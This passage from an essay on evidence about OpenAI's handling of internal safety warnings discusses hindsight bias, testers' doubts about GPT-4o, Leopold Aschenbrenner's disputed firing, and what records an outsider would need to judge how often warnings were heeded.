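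Hindsight can distort accounts of ignored warnings even when the witnesses are honest and have documents. After a break-in, reporters look for the email that predicted it, not for emails that predicted break-ins that never happened. If employees send executives 200 warnings a year and two turn out to matter, an accurate article about those two can still give a poor idea of how well executives handle warnings. The testers' feeling that GPT-4o was "slightly off" has the same problem, because OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model within a year, and testers may have had vague doubts about some of those as well.

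Some testimony also combines agreed facts with disputed causes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, sent its board a memo in 2023 arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024. He called the dismissal politically motivated, while the company said that he had leaked information and that the memo had nothing to do with his firing, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Nobody denies that he wrote the memo, but an outsider can't tell why he was fired.

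Testimony is strongest when it concerns a specific event that others can check. The emails about monitoring, OpenAI's own admission about GPT-4o and the forum posts from India all either predate the harm or come from the party with a reason to hide them. Statements about culture, such as Leike's and French-Owen's, help explain why such events happened but are weaker evidence of how common they are. To measure how common they are, an outsider would need a list of the warnings OpenAI's safety staff raised before each launch, including those that came to nothing, and a record of whether each one changed the model or its release date. If OpenAI learns from feedback in the way it describes, it would already have most of that list.
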